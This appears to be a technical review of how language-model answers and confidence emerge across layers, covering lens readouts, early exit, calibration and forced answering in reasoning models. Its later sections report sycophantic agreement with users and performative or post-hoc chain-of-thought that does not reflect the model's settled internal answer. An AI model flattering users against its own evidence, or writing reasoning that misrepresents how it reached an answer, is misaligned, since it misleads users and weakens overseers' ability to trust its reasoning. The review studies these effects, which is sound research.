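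When an early layer's prediction is wrong, it is often a very common token. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave four open models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, used the tuned lens to find the top token at each layer, and sorted these tokens by how common they are in English Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the 1,000 most common, it changed almost every time. Gupta and colleagues describe this process as "guess-then-refine", in which the lower layers predict words that are frequent in general and the upper layers replace them with words that fit the context.

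How early a model's final prediction first becomes its top choice depends on the type of token and its position in the answer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. For factual questions whose correct answer was three tokens long, Pythia's first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This would fit if "New" is hard to predict and "York City" then follows easily. Stopping at a fixed layer would therefore damage the start of an answer more than the rest of it.

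On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top ranks of the readouts in roughly the first half of the layers. The remaining layers determined which option ranked first, and in Pythia-6.9B the top option on MMLU changed repeatedly, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On a sentiment test, "positive" led on average until the last layer. If computation stops partway through these later layers, the answer is in the right format, but it may reflect a general bias towards one label more than the content of the question.

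### Is the answer in the state or in the readout?

A trained readout could contribute to the prediction itself. It might have learned facts or associations that the model hasn't yet used at that layer, or it might output a sensible default when the hidden state is uninformative. Either would make the model appear to reach an answer earlier than it does.

A probe trained on correct answers is the most exposed to this, since it can learn part of the task. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens on the model's own output, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the full model lacks. But the lens at layer 14 can still learn what layers 15 to 28 usually do with a given state. For example, if states that represent "planet" and "shortest orbit" usually lead to "Mercury", a linear map may be able to learn that shortcut even if the model doesn't compute the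 name until layer 20.

Gurnee and colleagues found that when a prompt required the model to work out an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the final output without showing that step. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) attributes the difference between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens to their objectives. The tuned lens is trained to recover the final output, while the Jacobian lens measures how sensitive the output is to the current state. High agreement between the tuned lens and the final output is therefore partly a result of training. It shows that the current state is enough to predict the output, which is useful to an engineer deciding when to stop, but not that the model has already reached that output.

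The default answer is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose a layer's state carried no information, so that the tuned lens had to give the same distribution q for every input. Its average KL divergence from the final outputs would be

average KL = constant − Σᵥ p̄(v) · log₂ q(v)

where p̄(v) is the final probability of token v averaged over all the training text. This is smallest when q = p̄. The trained lens would therefore report the model's average word frequencies, and its top prediction would always be a very common word such as "the". A tuned lens reading an empty state would look much like an early layer making a frequency-based guess.

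Gupta and colleagues ran several checks on whether the tuned lens itself produces the early predictions of common words. They found that each token's average probability under the lens matched its average at the final layer, which rules out a lens that exaggerates common words. They also argue that a biased lens would favour common words at every layer, whereas the tuned lens does so only at early ones. Neither check rules out a lens that falls back on word frequencies only when the hidden state gives it nothing better, because such a lens would also match the final-layer averages and favour common words only at early layers.

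They checked this more directly by retraining the lens with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This makes it unlikely that the lens predicts "the" merely because training rewarded it so often. But the lens still trained normally on "of", "and" and other common words. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that language models encode general word frequency along a single direction of their internal space. If so, a lens that learns to boost those other words could also boost "the".

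The logit lens, which has no training that could skew its results, shows the opposite pattern, with most early top predictions falling outside the 1,000 most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early layers, and note that random errors would mostly land in this group because it contains tens of thousands of tokens. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the early "guess" is visible only through a fitted lens. The evidence that later layers add context and change the prediction is much stronger than the evidence that the first layers actively predict common words.

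Common tokens can easily be mistaken for content that a lens has extracted from a model. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, one version of the Jacobian lens seemed to beat the logit lens on a ranking measure. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across 60 test prompts, and the top five were all fillers such as commas and spaces. Common tokens tend to score well on such a measure whether or not the lens has extracted anything.

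Interventions on the model give better evidence. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in a layer's state that most affected the tuned lens, then erased them from the state and let the model finish. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the final output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. In another test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from a different input and compared the resulting changes in the lens's prediction and the final output. These changes were more closely aligned at later layers, and somewhat more so for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. So the tuned lens draws on information that the model also uses, though it could be using that information sooner than the model does.

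Gupta and colleagues tested their two phases without a lens by using activation patching, which copies a state from one run of the model into another. They copied the vector from a sentiment question into an MMLU question at the same layer. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when the copied vector came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a late one. In three of the four models, this change happened close to the layer predicted from the tuned lens. The exception was Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the lens's top candidates. These results support the lens on when a model settles on a set of possible answers, but they don't test whether the lens correctly identifies the leading option.

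Readouts can also miss information that affects the model's answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), both the logit lens and patching indicated that the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. But patching also showed that a misleading opinion in the prompt began to affect the answer at around layer 12. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. These vectors could steer the model towards correct answers, yet neither the logit lens nor a tuned lens could read those answers from them. The largest improvement from tuning raised the share of top tokens related to the correct output from 3.4% to 5.3%. This tuned lens could rescale the numbers in a vector but not mix them, so the full version might have done better.

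An untrained lens is therefore more likely to show an answer later than the model reaches it, and a trained lens to show it earlier. When both show the same answer at the same layer, there is good reason to think the model has reached it by then. When only the trained lens shows it, the safer conclusion is that the answer can be predicted from that layer. In either case, the probability given to the answer may still be miscalibrated.

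### When an earlier layer does better than the last

The logit lens can't add knowledge, so it is striking when its reading of a middle layer is more accurate than the full model's output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, produced this effect by giving models misleading examples. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples before the question. Their labels were either all correct or systematically swapped, so that every positive sentence, for instance, was labelled "negative". The experiment covered 14 text-classification datasets and 11 models.

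GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after swapped ones. When Halawi and colleagues deleted every layer after layer 16, it averaged 64.0% and 47.7%. Stopping early raised accuracy by about 10 points after swapped examples and lowered it by 1.5 after correct ones. On nearly every dataset, accuracy was similar in the two conditions up to layer 13 and diverged between layers 13 and 14. The effect was much smaller in some other models. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, gained 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5.

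These figures use what Halawi and colleagues call calibrated accuracy. For a two-label task, they count an answer as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median for the dataset. This does not measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The median threshold removes any constant preference for one label, but it requires results from many questions. A single partial answer, read without this correction, could be less accurate than these figures suggest.

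Most of the accuracy loss came from attention. Deleting only the late attention heads, which fetch information from earlier text, brought GPT-J to 47.6%, while deleting only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues identified five "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat those labels. Removing these five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped examples by an average of 38.9%, whereas removing five random heads barely reduced it.

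Whether the final answer is a mistake depends on which labels count as correct. After 40 examples with swapped labels, a user might want the swap to continue, and the final layers follow that pattern. The middle layers seem to score better on the true labels because the examples have not yet changed the prediction, not because the model worked out the truth and then lost it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) finds that the heads that copy false labels also contribute to useful abilities, such as applying a cipher or adding in base 8. Removing them could therefore make a model worse at following unusual but legitimate instructions.

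Later experiments have reproduced the basic finding. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to extend it to BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens works poorly. In the three models they tested, accuracy after misleading examples peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. With misleading examples, stopping at the first layer whose confidence passed a threshold outperformed the full model on most datasets, for a broad range of thresholds.

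The mechanism may differ between models. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found neurons in the late MLPs of Qwen3-4B that favour the misleading answer, mostly in layers 33 to 35, although the search covered only layers 24 to 35. Not every harmful influence in a prompt produces a late reversal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied the logit lens to prompts where a user states a correct or incorrect opinion. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the two kinds of prompt kept growing up to the last layer, so there was no middle-layer peak that early stopping could use.

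A model's predictions can also become less accurate in later layers without misleading examples. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma models sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities were known. Predictions read from early-to-middle layers with a tuned lens were closer to those probabilities than the final output was. The lens was trained only to match the final output, so its training can't have directly rewarded this greater accuracy. The paper suggests that patterns learned from ordinary text, which are usually helpful, dominate in the later layers.

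*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss on a much simpler task, counting how often a letter occurs in a word. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Yet probes could recover the correct count from early and middle layers, and patching identified components in the last two layers, mainly MLPs, that lowered the correct count's score. The probes were trained on correct counts, so they may have done some of the counting themselves, even though the test words weren't in their training data. Patching avoids this problem because it measures how the model's own components affect the answer.

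## Is the confidence read from intermediate layers calibrated?

The raw confidence at an intermediate layer is often miscalibrated, even where the layer's answers are already as accurate as the full model's. This is probably because training rewards calibration only at the end. In pretraining, a model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives 80% to its answers on two-option questions, and 65% of them are right. Its average loss is

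−0.65 · ln 0.80 − 0.35 · ln 0.20 = 0.708

Giving 65% instead would lower the loss to 0.647, so training pushes the final output towards 65%. A readout at layer 14 isn't part of this loss, so nothing pushes its confidence towards its accuracy.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops this idea into a theory of when a model's final answers should be calibrated. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, and it predicts that written reasoning can disrupt calibration. The final layer is therefore not always a well-calibrated standard either.

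### Accuracy settles before confidence

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured accuracy and calibration after every layer of four models on about 14,000 MMLU questions. They used the logit lens to read an answer from each layer and scored that answer against the answer key. For one-letter answers, this is the same as testing a model that stops at that layer. Each model has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31.

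| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

If Phi-2 stopped at layer 28, it would answer about as well as the full model but be much more overconfident. Joshi and colleagues call the last few layers a "confidence correction phase" because these layers bring confidence back towards accuracy while barely changing the answers. Stopping earlier isn't necessarily worse. Llama-3-8B is near its full accuracy by layer 17, and its ECE starts climbing only at layer 25, so its confidence is probably more reliable at layer 20 than at layer 28.

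The word "correction" suggests that the model first becomes too confident and then fixes the mistake. Alternatively, the state at layer 28 may not yet be in the format that the output step requires, and the logit lens turns this mismatch into excess confidence. A tuned lens could help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, an engineer who stops the model at layer 28 and uses its ordinary output step gets overconfident predictions.

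Joshi and colleagues also tried to reproduce the correction by hand. They took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the running vector, scaled each change to length 1, and averaged them:

ĉ = ⅓ (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁), where cᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) / ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖

Adding a multiple of ĉ to Phi-2's upper-layer states lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the same method gave no consistent improvement in the other three models. In Phi-2, the vector may work much like the constant in a tuned lens, by supplying part of what the skipped layers usually add. The other models may adjust confidence differently for each question, which a fixed vector can't reproduce.

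The pattern is also less clear outside MMLU. On tests of grammar, everyday causation and film-review sentiment, Phi-2's accuracy kept rising through the upper layers, so any change in calibration was hard to separate from the improvement in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the error went the other way, with confidence often below accuracy, especially in earlier layers.

### Early confidence in the final answer

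In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to find the reverse near the end of the network. They tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions, using MMLU translated into 14 languages and a reading test in 122 language variants. In English, the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved steadily with depth and was best at the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier.

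However, their confidence score isn't the one that a stopped model would report. They let the model finish, note its final answer, and look up the probability that an earlier layer gave to that answer:

confidence at layer 29 = p₂₉(final answer)

Zhou and colleagues compare the confidence an intermediate layer gives the model's final answer with whether that answer is correct. Suppose the model's final answer is Mercury, which is correct, but layer 29 gives Venus 55% and Mercury 35%. They would record 35% confidence in a correct answer, but a model stopped at layer 29 would answer Venus with 55% confidence and be wrong.

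Their choice suits their purpose, which is to tell users how far to trust the answer they see. The results show that late layers contain useful evidence about whether the final answer is right, but not that a model stopped at those layers would be calibrated. On every question, the stopped model's confidence would be the layer's highest probability, which is at least as high as the probability the layer assigns to the final answer. The two probabilities are equal only when the layer's most probable answer is already the final answer, which is probably common in the last few layers. The stopped model's accuracy might also differ from the full model's.

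This table gives results for two 8-billion-parameter models on held-out questions, averaged over languages. Aya is built for many languages. Zhou and colleagues propose LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble). For each language, it averages the probabilities from all the layers that were better calibrated than the final layer on a separate set of questions.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Aya: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
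|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.71 | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.67 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.227 | 0.68 |

For Llama 3.1, moving to the best single layer cut ECE by more than a third but barely changed the Brier score. The Brier score, unlike ECE, doesn't depend on bins, and some of the ECE figures look odd. In Chinese, Llama 3.1's confidence averaged 23.2% and its accuracy was 23.1%, with most confidences close to the average. The usual formula should then give a small ECE, but the reported value is 0.419. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to accuracy below chance and advise against interpreting calibration in such cases. Bins with very few answers may instead have counted too heavily, which would also affect other languages. The evidence for LACE is stronger because all three measures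 improved for Llama 3.1.

The scoring may also explain part of Llama 3.1's apparent underconfidence outside English. In Japanese, its chosen option had an average probability of 24.0% and was right 43.0% of the time. The highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 can't be below 25%, so these probabilities must be computed over the whole vocabulary. Much of the remaining probability presumably went to tokens other than the four answer letters. A layer could then look underconfident because it puts little probability on the letters overall, even if one letter is much more probable than the other three. But English kept its advantage when Zhou and colleagues scored the full text of each option, so the answer format can't explain the whole gap between languages.

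Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers adapt to English at the expense of other languages, which fits their results but is untested. Their disagreement with Joshi and colleagues over English is easier to understand, because the two experiments differ in the model version, the prompts (Zhou and colleagues gave eight worked examples) and the definition of a layer's confidence.

### The same news in another style

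Singh and colleagues scored each layer's own answer on whether news articles were real or fake. In all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, ECE rose after the answer emerged and fell in the last layers, as Joshi and colleagues had also found. The last layers removed nearly all the calibration error for Llama-3-8B on the LUN news collection, where the model ended with 86.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016. On GossipCop, a harder set of celebrity news, the three models ended with ECEs between 0.173 and 0.289.

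These curves are not very informative below about layer 22 of 32, where the top token is often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. In the MMLU experiment, by contrast, accuracy began near 25%, which suggests that only the option letters counted, and Llama-3-8B started to improve at layer 15. The tasks differ, but part of this seven-layer gap is probably due to the model favouring an option before that option's letter becomes the top token.

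Singh and colleagues then tested articles that a language model had rewritten to mislead detectors. The fake stories imitated CNN or the New York Times, and the real ones imitated tabloids such as the National Enquirer. Averaged over four versions of this attack, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. The most damaging version lowered accuracy to between 31% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

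Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on LUN fell from 87% on the original articles to 49% on the rewritten ones, while its ECE rose from 0.016 to 0.335. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so confidence averaged about 87% on the original articles and at most 82% on the rewritten ones. Singh and colleagues describe confidence of around 95% in the upper layers under attack, so the last layers may still have lowered it, but by far too little to match the accuracy.

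Stopping earlier wouldn't have solved the problem, because average accuracy on the attacked LUN articles stayed at or below chance throughout the upper layers. In the misleading examples that Halawi and colleagues used, by contrast, a middle layer gave better answers than the last layer.

In a separate comparison, Singh and colleagues changed only the tone of each article. Objective or neutral rewrites changed the final ECE by −0.03 to +0.10, and their curves stayed close to the originals through the upper layers. Sensational or emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40, and their curves diverged in the layers that normally correct confidence. The models probably treat an alarmist tone as a sign of fake news. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and the researchers didn't check whether the models would do as badly on an unrelated question about the same articles. The higher ECE might come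 from unfamiliar text in general.

### Raw and learned calibration

So far, the confidence has come from the model's own output step. A layer can fail this test and still contain the information needed for a good estimate. Someone with labelled examples can then learn a correction. In symbols, raw calibration at layer 28 requires

P(correct | raw confidence = p) = p

Learned calibration requires only some function g of the layer's state h₂₈ for which

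P(correct | g(h₂₈) = p) = p

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a function that always reports the layer's average accuracy would meet it. A claim of learned calibration is therefore interesting only if the confidence estimate also separates right answers from wrong ones.

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) presents model-internal confidence estimators (MICE), which estimate whether a language model has written a correct tool call, such as a request to a weather service for a five-day forecast. After the model has written the complete call, MICE uses the logit lens to decode a version of it from every earlier layer. Early layers give apparently random strings, while later ones contain recognisable pieces such as "Sydney" and "weather".

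A separate language model scores how similar each layer's version is to the final call. For a 32-layer model this gives 31 similarity scores, s₁ to s₃₁. MICE adds the model's raw confidence c, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the call, leaving out formatting. In its simpler form, a logistic regression combines them:

P(correct) = σ(b + w₀c + w₁s₁ + … + w₃₁s₃₁)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and the weights come from 1,500 labelled calls. The other form replaces this equation with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns.

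The table compares the random forest with the raw confidence and with a simple recalibration that replaces each raw confidence with the accuracy on similar training examples. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that avoids fixed bins. Utility is the average score of a system that gains 1 point for executing a correct call, loses 1 for executing an incorrect one, and gets 0 for declining.

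| Model | Error: raw | Recalibrated | MICE | Utility: raw | Recalibrated | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.184 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.229 | 0.050 | 0.032 | −0.129 | 0.017 | 0.072 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.312 | 0.036 | 0.041 | −0.209 | 0.000 | 0.071 |

Simple recalibration removes most of the calibration error without using any intermediate layers, but MICE identifies more of the calls worth executing. This difference matters most when wrong calls carry a large penalty. If a correct call gains 1 point and a wrong call loses 9, executing a call with probability p of being correct is worthwhile only if p − 9(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.9. With this penalty, decisions based on raw confidence lost between 0.32 and 1.53 points per call, and those based on simple recalibration rejected every call. Decisions based on MICE gained only 0.01 to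 0.02 points.

Subramani and colleagues suspected that a call which forms gradually across the layers should be trusted more than one which changes sharply in the last few. The evidence for this is modest, since similarity scores were only slightly higher for correct calls and raw confidence was the most important input. With logistic regression, confidence alone did about as well as confidence combined with the similarity scores. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used a tuned lens to track the probability of the final token through the layers of five models, and found largely similar paths for certain and uncertain outputs. The random forest may be picking up small differences that are lost when the paths are averaged.

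In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict whether six models' answers were correct on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and on MMLU. One set of inputs came from the logit lens at every layer, including how spread out its probabilities were and how highly it ranked the token the model eventually wrote. With these inputs, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. The models' own ratings of their MMLU answers had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.63. In every model, the layers before the last, taken together, predicted correctness better than the last layer alone.

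AUROC measures discrimination, so these results don't establish that the forests' estimates are calibrated. They suggest, however, that intermediate layers contain enough information for a useful calibrated estimate. The best classifiers may have learned which kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about the particular answer. Their estimates would still be useful in that case, but they might fail on a new kind of question.

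A single layer may hold most of this information. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained probes on the activations themselves and found no benefit from combining the best three to five layers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, who gave their classifier only a few summary numbers per layer. A late layer's full vector is a running total, so it can retain much of what earlier layers added.

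Early stopping can use only the inputs that exist when the model stops. MICE compares every layer with the finished call, and several of the logit lens inputs that Liu and colleagues use also refer to the final token, so an engineer couldn't use either method at layer 14 to decide whether to continue. Liu and colleagues also trained forests on the activations of one layer at a time, which doesn't require the final answer. Even at the best layer, the AUROC was lower, between 0.58 and 0.77, and performance generally improved with depth. These forests predicted whether the final answer was correct, so a system that stops at layer 14 would need a forest trained on the answers it gives there.

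### Does a correction work on new data?

A correction learned in one setting can be wrong in another because the direction of the error varies. The upper layers were overconfident on MMLU and on fake news, but underconfident on TruthfulQA. At the last layer, Llama 3.1 was mostly underconfident outside English, while Aya's confidence averaged 77% and its accuracy was about 49%. When Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature for all languages, Aya's ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.154, but Llama 3.1's rose from 0.224 to 0.234.

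Choosing layers separately for each language worked better. The layers selected on the reading test still gave useful calibration on translated MMLU, although only about half overlapped with the layers selected on translated MMLU itself. Mislabelling the language of 20% of the questions raised LACE's ECE by less than 0.01. LACE needs labelled questions in each language. With 500 questions, it selected nearly the same layers as with 1,000, but with 100 the overlap was only about half.

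The benefit was less consistent when Llama 3.1 wrote its own answers. Zhou and colleagues chose one layer for all languages using some questions and tested it on others. On school mathematics, average ECE outside English fell from 0.384 to 0.251. On open factual questions, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.240 outside English and rose from 0.155 to 0.250 in English.

Choosing the best layer on the same questions used to test it makes the results look better. In Bengali mathematics, this reduced ECE from 0.660 at the last layer to 0.016 at layer 23. The model solved only 18% of those problems, so a layer could score this well by assigning about 18% confidence to every answer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a calibrated probe at every layer of 12 models and compares the layers on the same data, but it uses that comparison only to select a layer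 and runs the final test on separate questions.

Subramani and colleagues similarly tested MICE on unfamiliar tools, training it on 49 tools, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for all 50. MICE was still far better calibrated than the raw confidence, but it lost its advantage in utility and did about as well as simple recalibration fitted on examples of every tool. What it had learned about confidence in general carried over to new tools, but its extra ability to pick out correct calls seems to have depended on training with the tool in question.

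## What does a reasoning model answer when its reasoning is cut off?

In forced answering, researchers usually save the whole reasoning trace from a complete run, cut copies of it at chosen points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and make the model answer from each copy. They compare these answers with the final output to see when the answer settles, and with an answer key to see how much accuracy the missing reasoning would have added.

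Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made early use of this procedure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether a model's reasoning was post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled. Their 175-billion-parameter assistant wrote 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut, and recorded how often it matched the answer given after the complete chain.

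The second column of this table shows the share of forced answers that differed from the final one, averaged over the cutting points.

| Test | Forced answers that differ | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
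| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model almost always gave the same answer wherever its reasoning was cut off. On AQuA, the complete chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers the model gave with no reasoning. Reasoning also changed many answers on LogiQA but raised accuracy by only one point, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag.

### Interrupting long reasoning

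Wu and colleagues tested much longer traces, on mathematics and programming problems. Their main experiments used three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They interrupted the models in three ways. A hard interruption ends the reasoning, a soft one asks the model to hurry but lets it continue, and an update changes the problem while the model is working on it.

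How much an early hard interruption lowered accuracy depended on the problem. Wu and colleagues grouped problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by the length of the uninterrupted trace, which they used as a rough measure of difficulty. In the group with the shortest traces, hard interruptions had almost no effect on the accuracy of the three main models. In the middle groups, earlier interruptions clearly lowered accuracy. In the group with the longest traces, accuracy was already low without an interruption, so it could not fall much further. A single accuracy curve for a whole test averages over these groups.

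Hard interruptions also led to the reasoning leakage described earlier, where a model continues reasoning inside its answer. In mathematics, Wu and colleagues limited this by supplying the start of a formatted answer, which made the responses shorter but less accurate. In programming, requiring a format had little effect.

In one case, the leaked reasoning came after the answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, had to work out Caroline's age, given that Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. When forced to answer, it wrote 12, then explained its steps and gave a second, correct answer of 24. The response's score therefore depends on whether the scorer reads the first answer or the last. Only the first is a partial answer, meaning the answer the model would give at the point where its reasoning is cut off.

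Soft interruptions caused a different problem, which Wu and colleagues call panic. They count a run as panic if the model closes its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 30.5% of AIME runs interrupted 30% of the way through, but in only 4.6% of those interrupted at 90%. On hard problems, panic lowered accuracy by up to 30%. Panic was more common in the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS than in the smaller one.

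One of these failures shows that a rushed answer can be worse than the reasoning behind it. GPT-OSS had to find the probability that a lottery player who wins any prize has won the grand prize. Its trace had already established that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize, and only one draw wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. After the request to hurry, the model closed its reasoning and correctly repeated the figure of 115 in its answer, but then wrote the probability as 1/105.

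Updates lowered accuracy by as much as 60% when they arrived late. Models often generated text doubting that the update was genuine, then continued solving the original problem. On the easier mathematics tests, Wu and colleagues fixed this by adding a sentence, written as if by the model, confirming that the update came from the user. The wording of an inserted prompt can therefore affect the result considerably.

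### Reasoning Theater

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how early one can predict a model's final answer, and whether the written reasoning reveals it just as early. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

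Three methods were used to predict the model's final answer from each partial trace. Forced answering supplied the opening of a data record with a field for the answer and compared the probabilities of the four letters. The second method was an attention probe, a classifier that uses learned weights to pool one layer's activations over all the tokens so far. It was trained on MMLU traces cut at random points. In the third method, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the partial text and named the answer the reasoning seemed to be heading towards, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign. All three methods count as accurate if they predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

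On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the attention probe, which pools over tokens, averaged 88.0% accuracy across positions, while a linear probe that used one token at a time scored 31.9%. The answer therefore seems to be readable at some tokens and not at others. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, about the level of chance. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe reads out the answer without solving the question. But random labels contain nothing that could help on new questions, so even a probe capable of learning part of the task would score near chance when trained on them. Forced answering is a better check because it involves no training, and it gave similar results.

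On MMLU, the probe and forced answering both predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace and compared the slopes:

gap = | average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of text-reader accuracy |

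They calculated the same gap for forced answering.

| Model and test | Probe against text reader | Forced answering against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The average slope of a curve over the whole trace is roughly its total rise. A gap of 0.417 therefore means the text reader gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe between start and finish, mostly because the probe had less left to gain. A gap of 0.012 means the two rose by about the same amount, but they could still differ in accuracy, since a text reader that stayed 30 points behind the probe throughout would have a gap of zero.

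Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model's answer can already be read from its internal state but the text continues as if the question were open. In one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", their probe gave one option a probability over 90% before the reasoning began. The text then went through all four options three times, and the probe's prediction didn't change. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is common on questions that mainly require recall and much rarer on those that require several steps.

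The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA is still about half its gap on MMLU. GPT-OSS also wrote fewer reasoning steps, which makes its curves noisier, and its probe predicted only 50.7% of final answers on GPQA. The gaps are probably larger because the text reader was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess and to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral. A less cautious reader might have identified some answers sooner.

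Model size mattered too. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the trace, was 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1. A larger model probably recalls more answers directly and so needs less written reasoning for the same question.

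Although Boppana and colleagues trained the probes only on MMLU, the probes' confidence was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1 on both MMLU and GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was well calibrated on MMLU but too high on GPQA. The probes learned to predict the model's final choice rather than the correct one, so the researchers checked the early-exit answers against the answer key.

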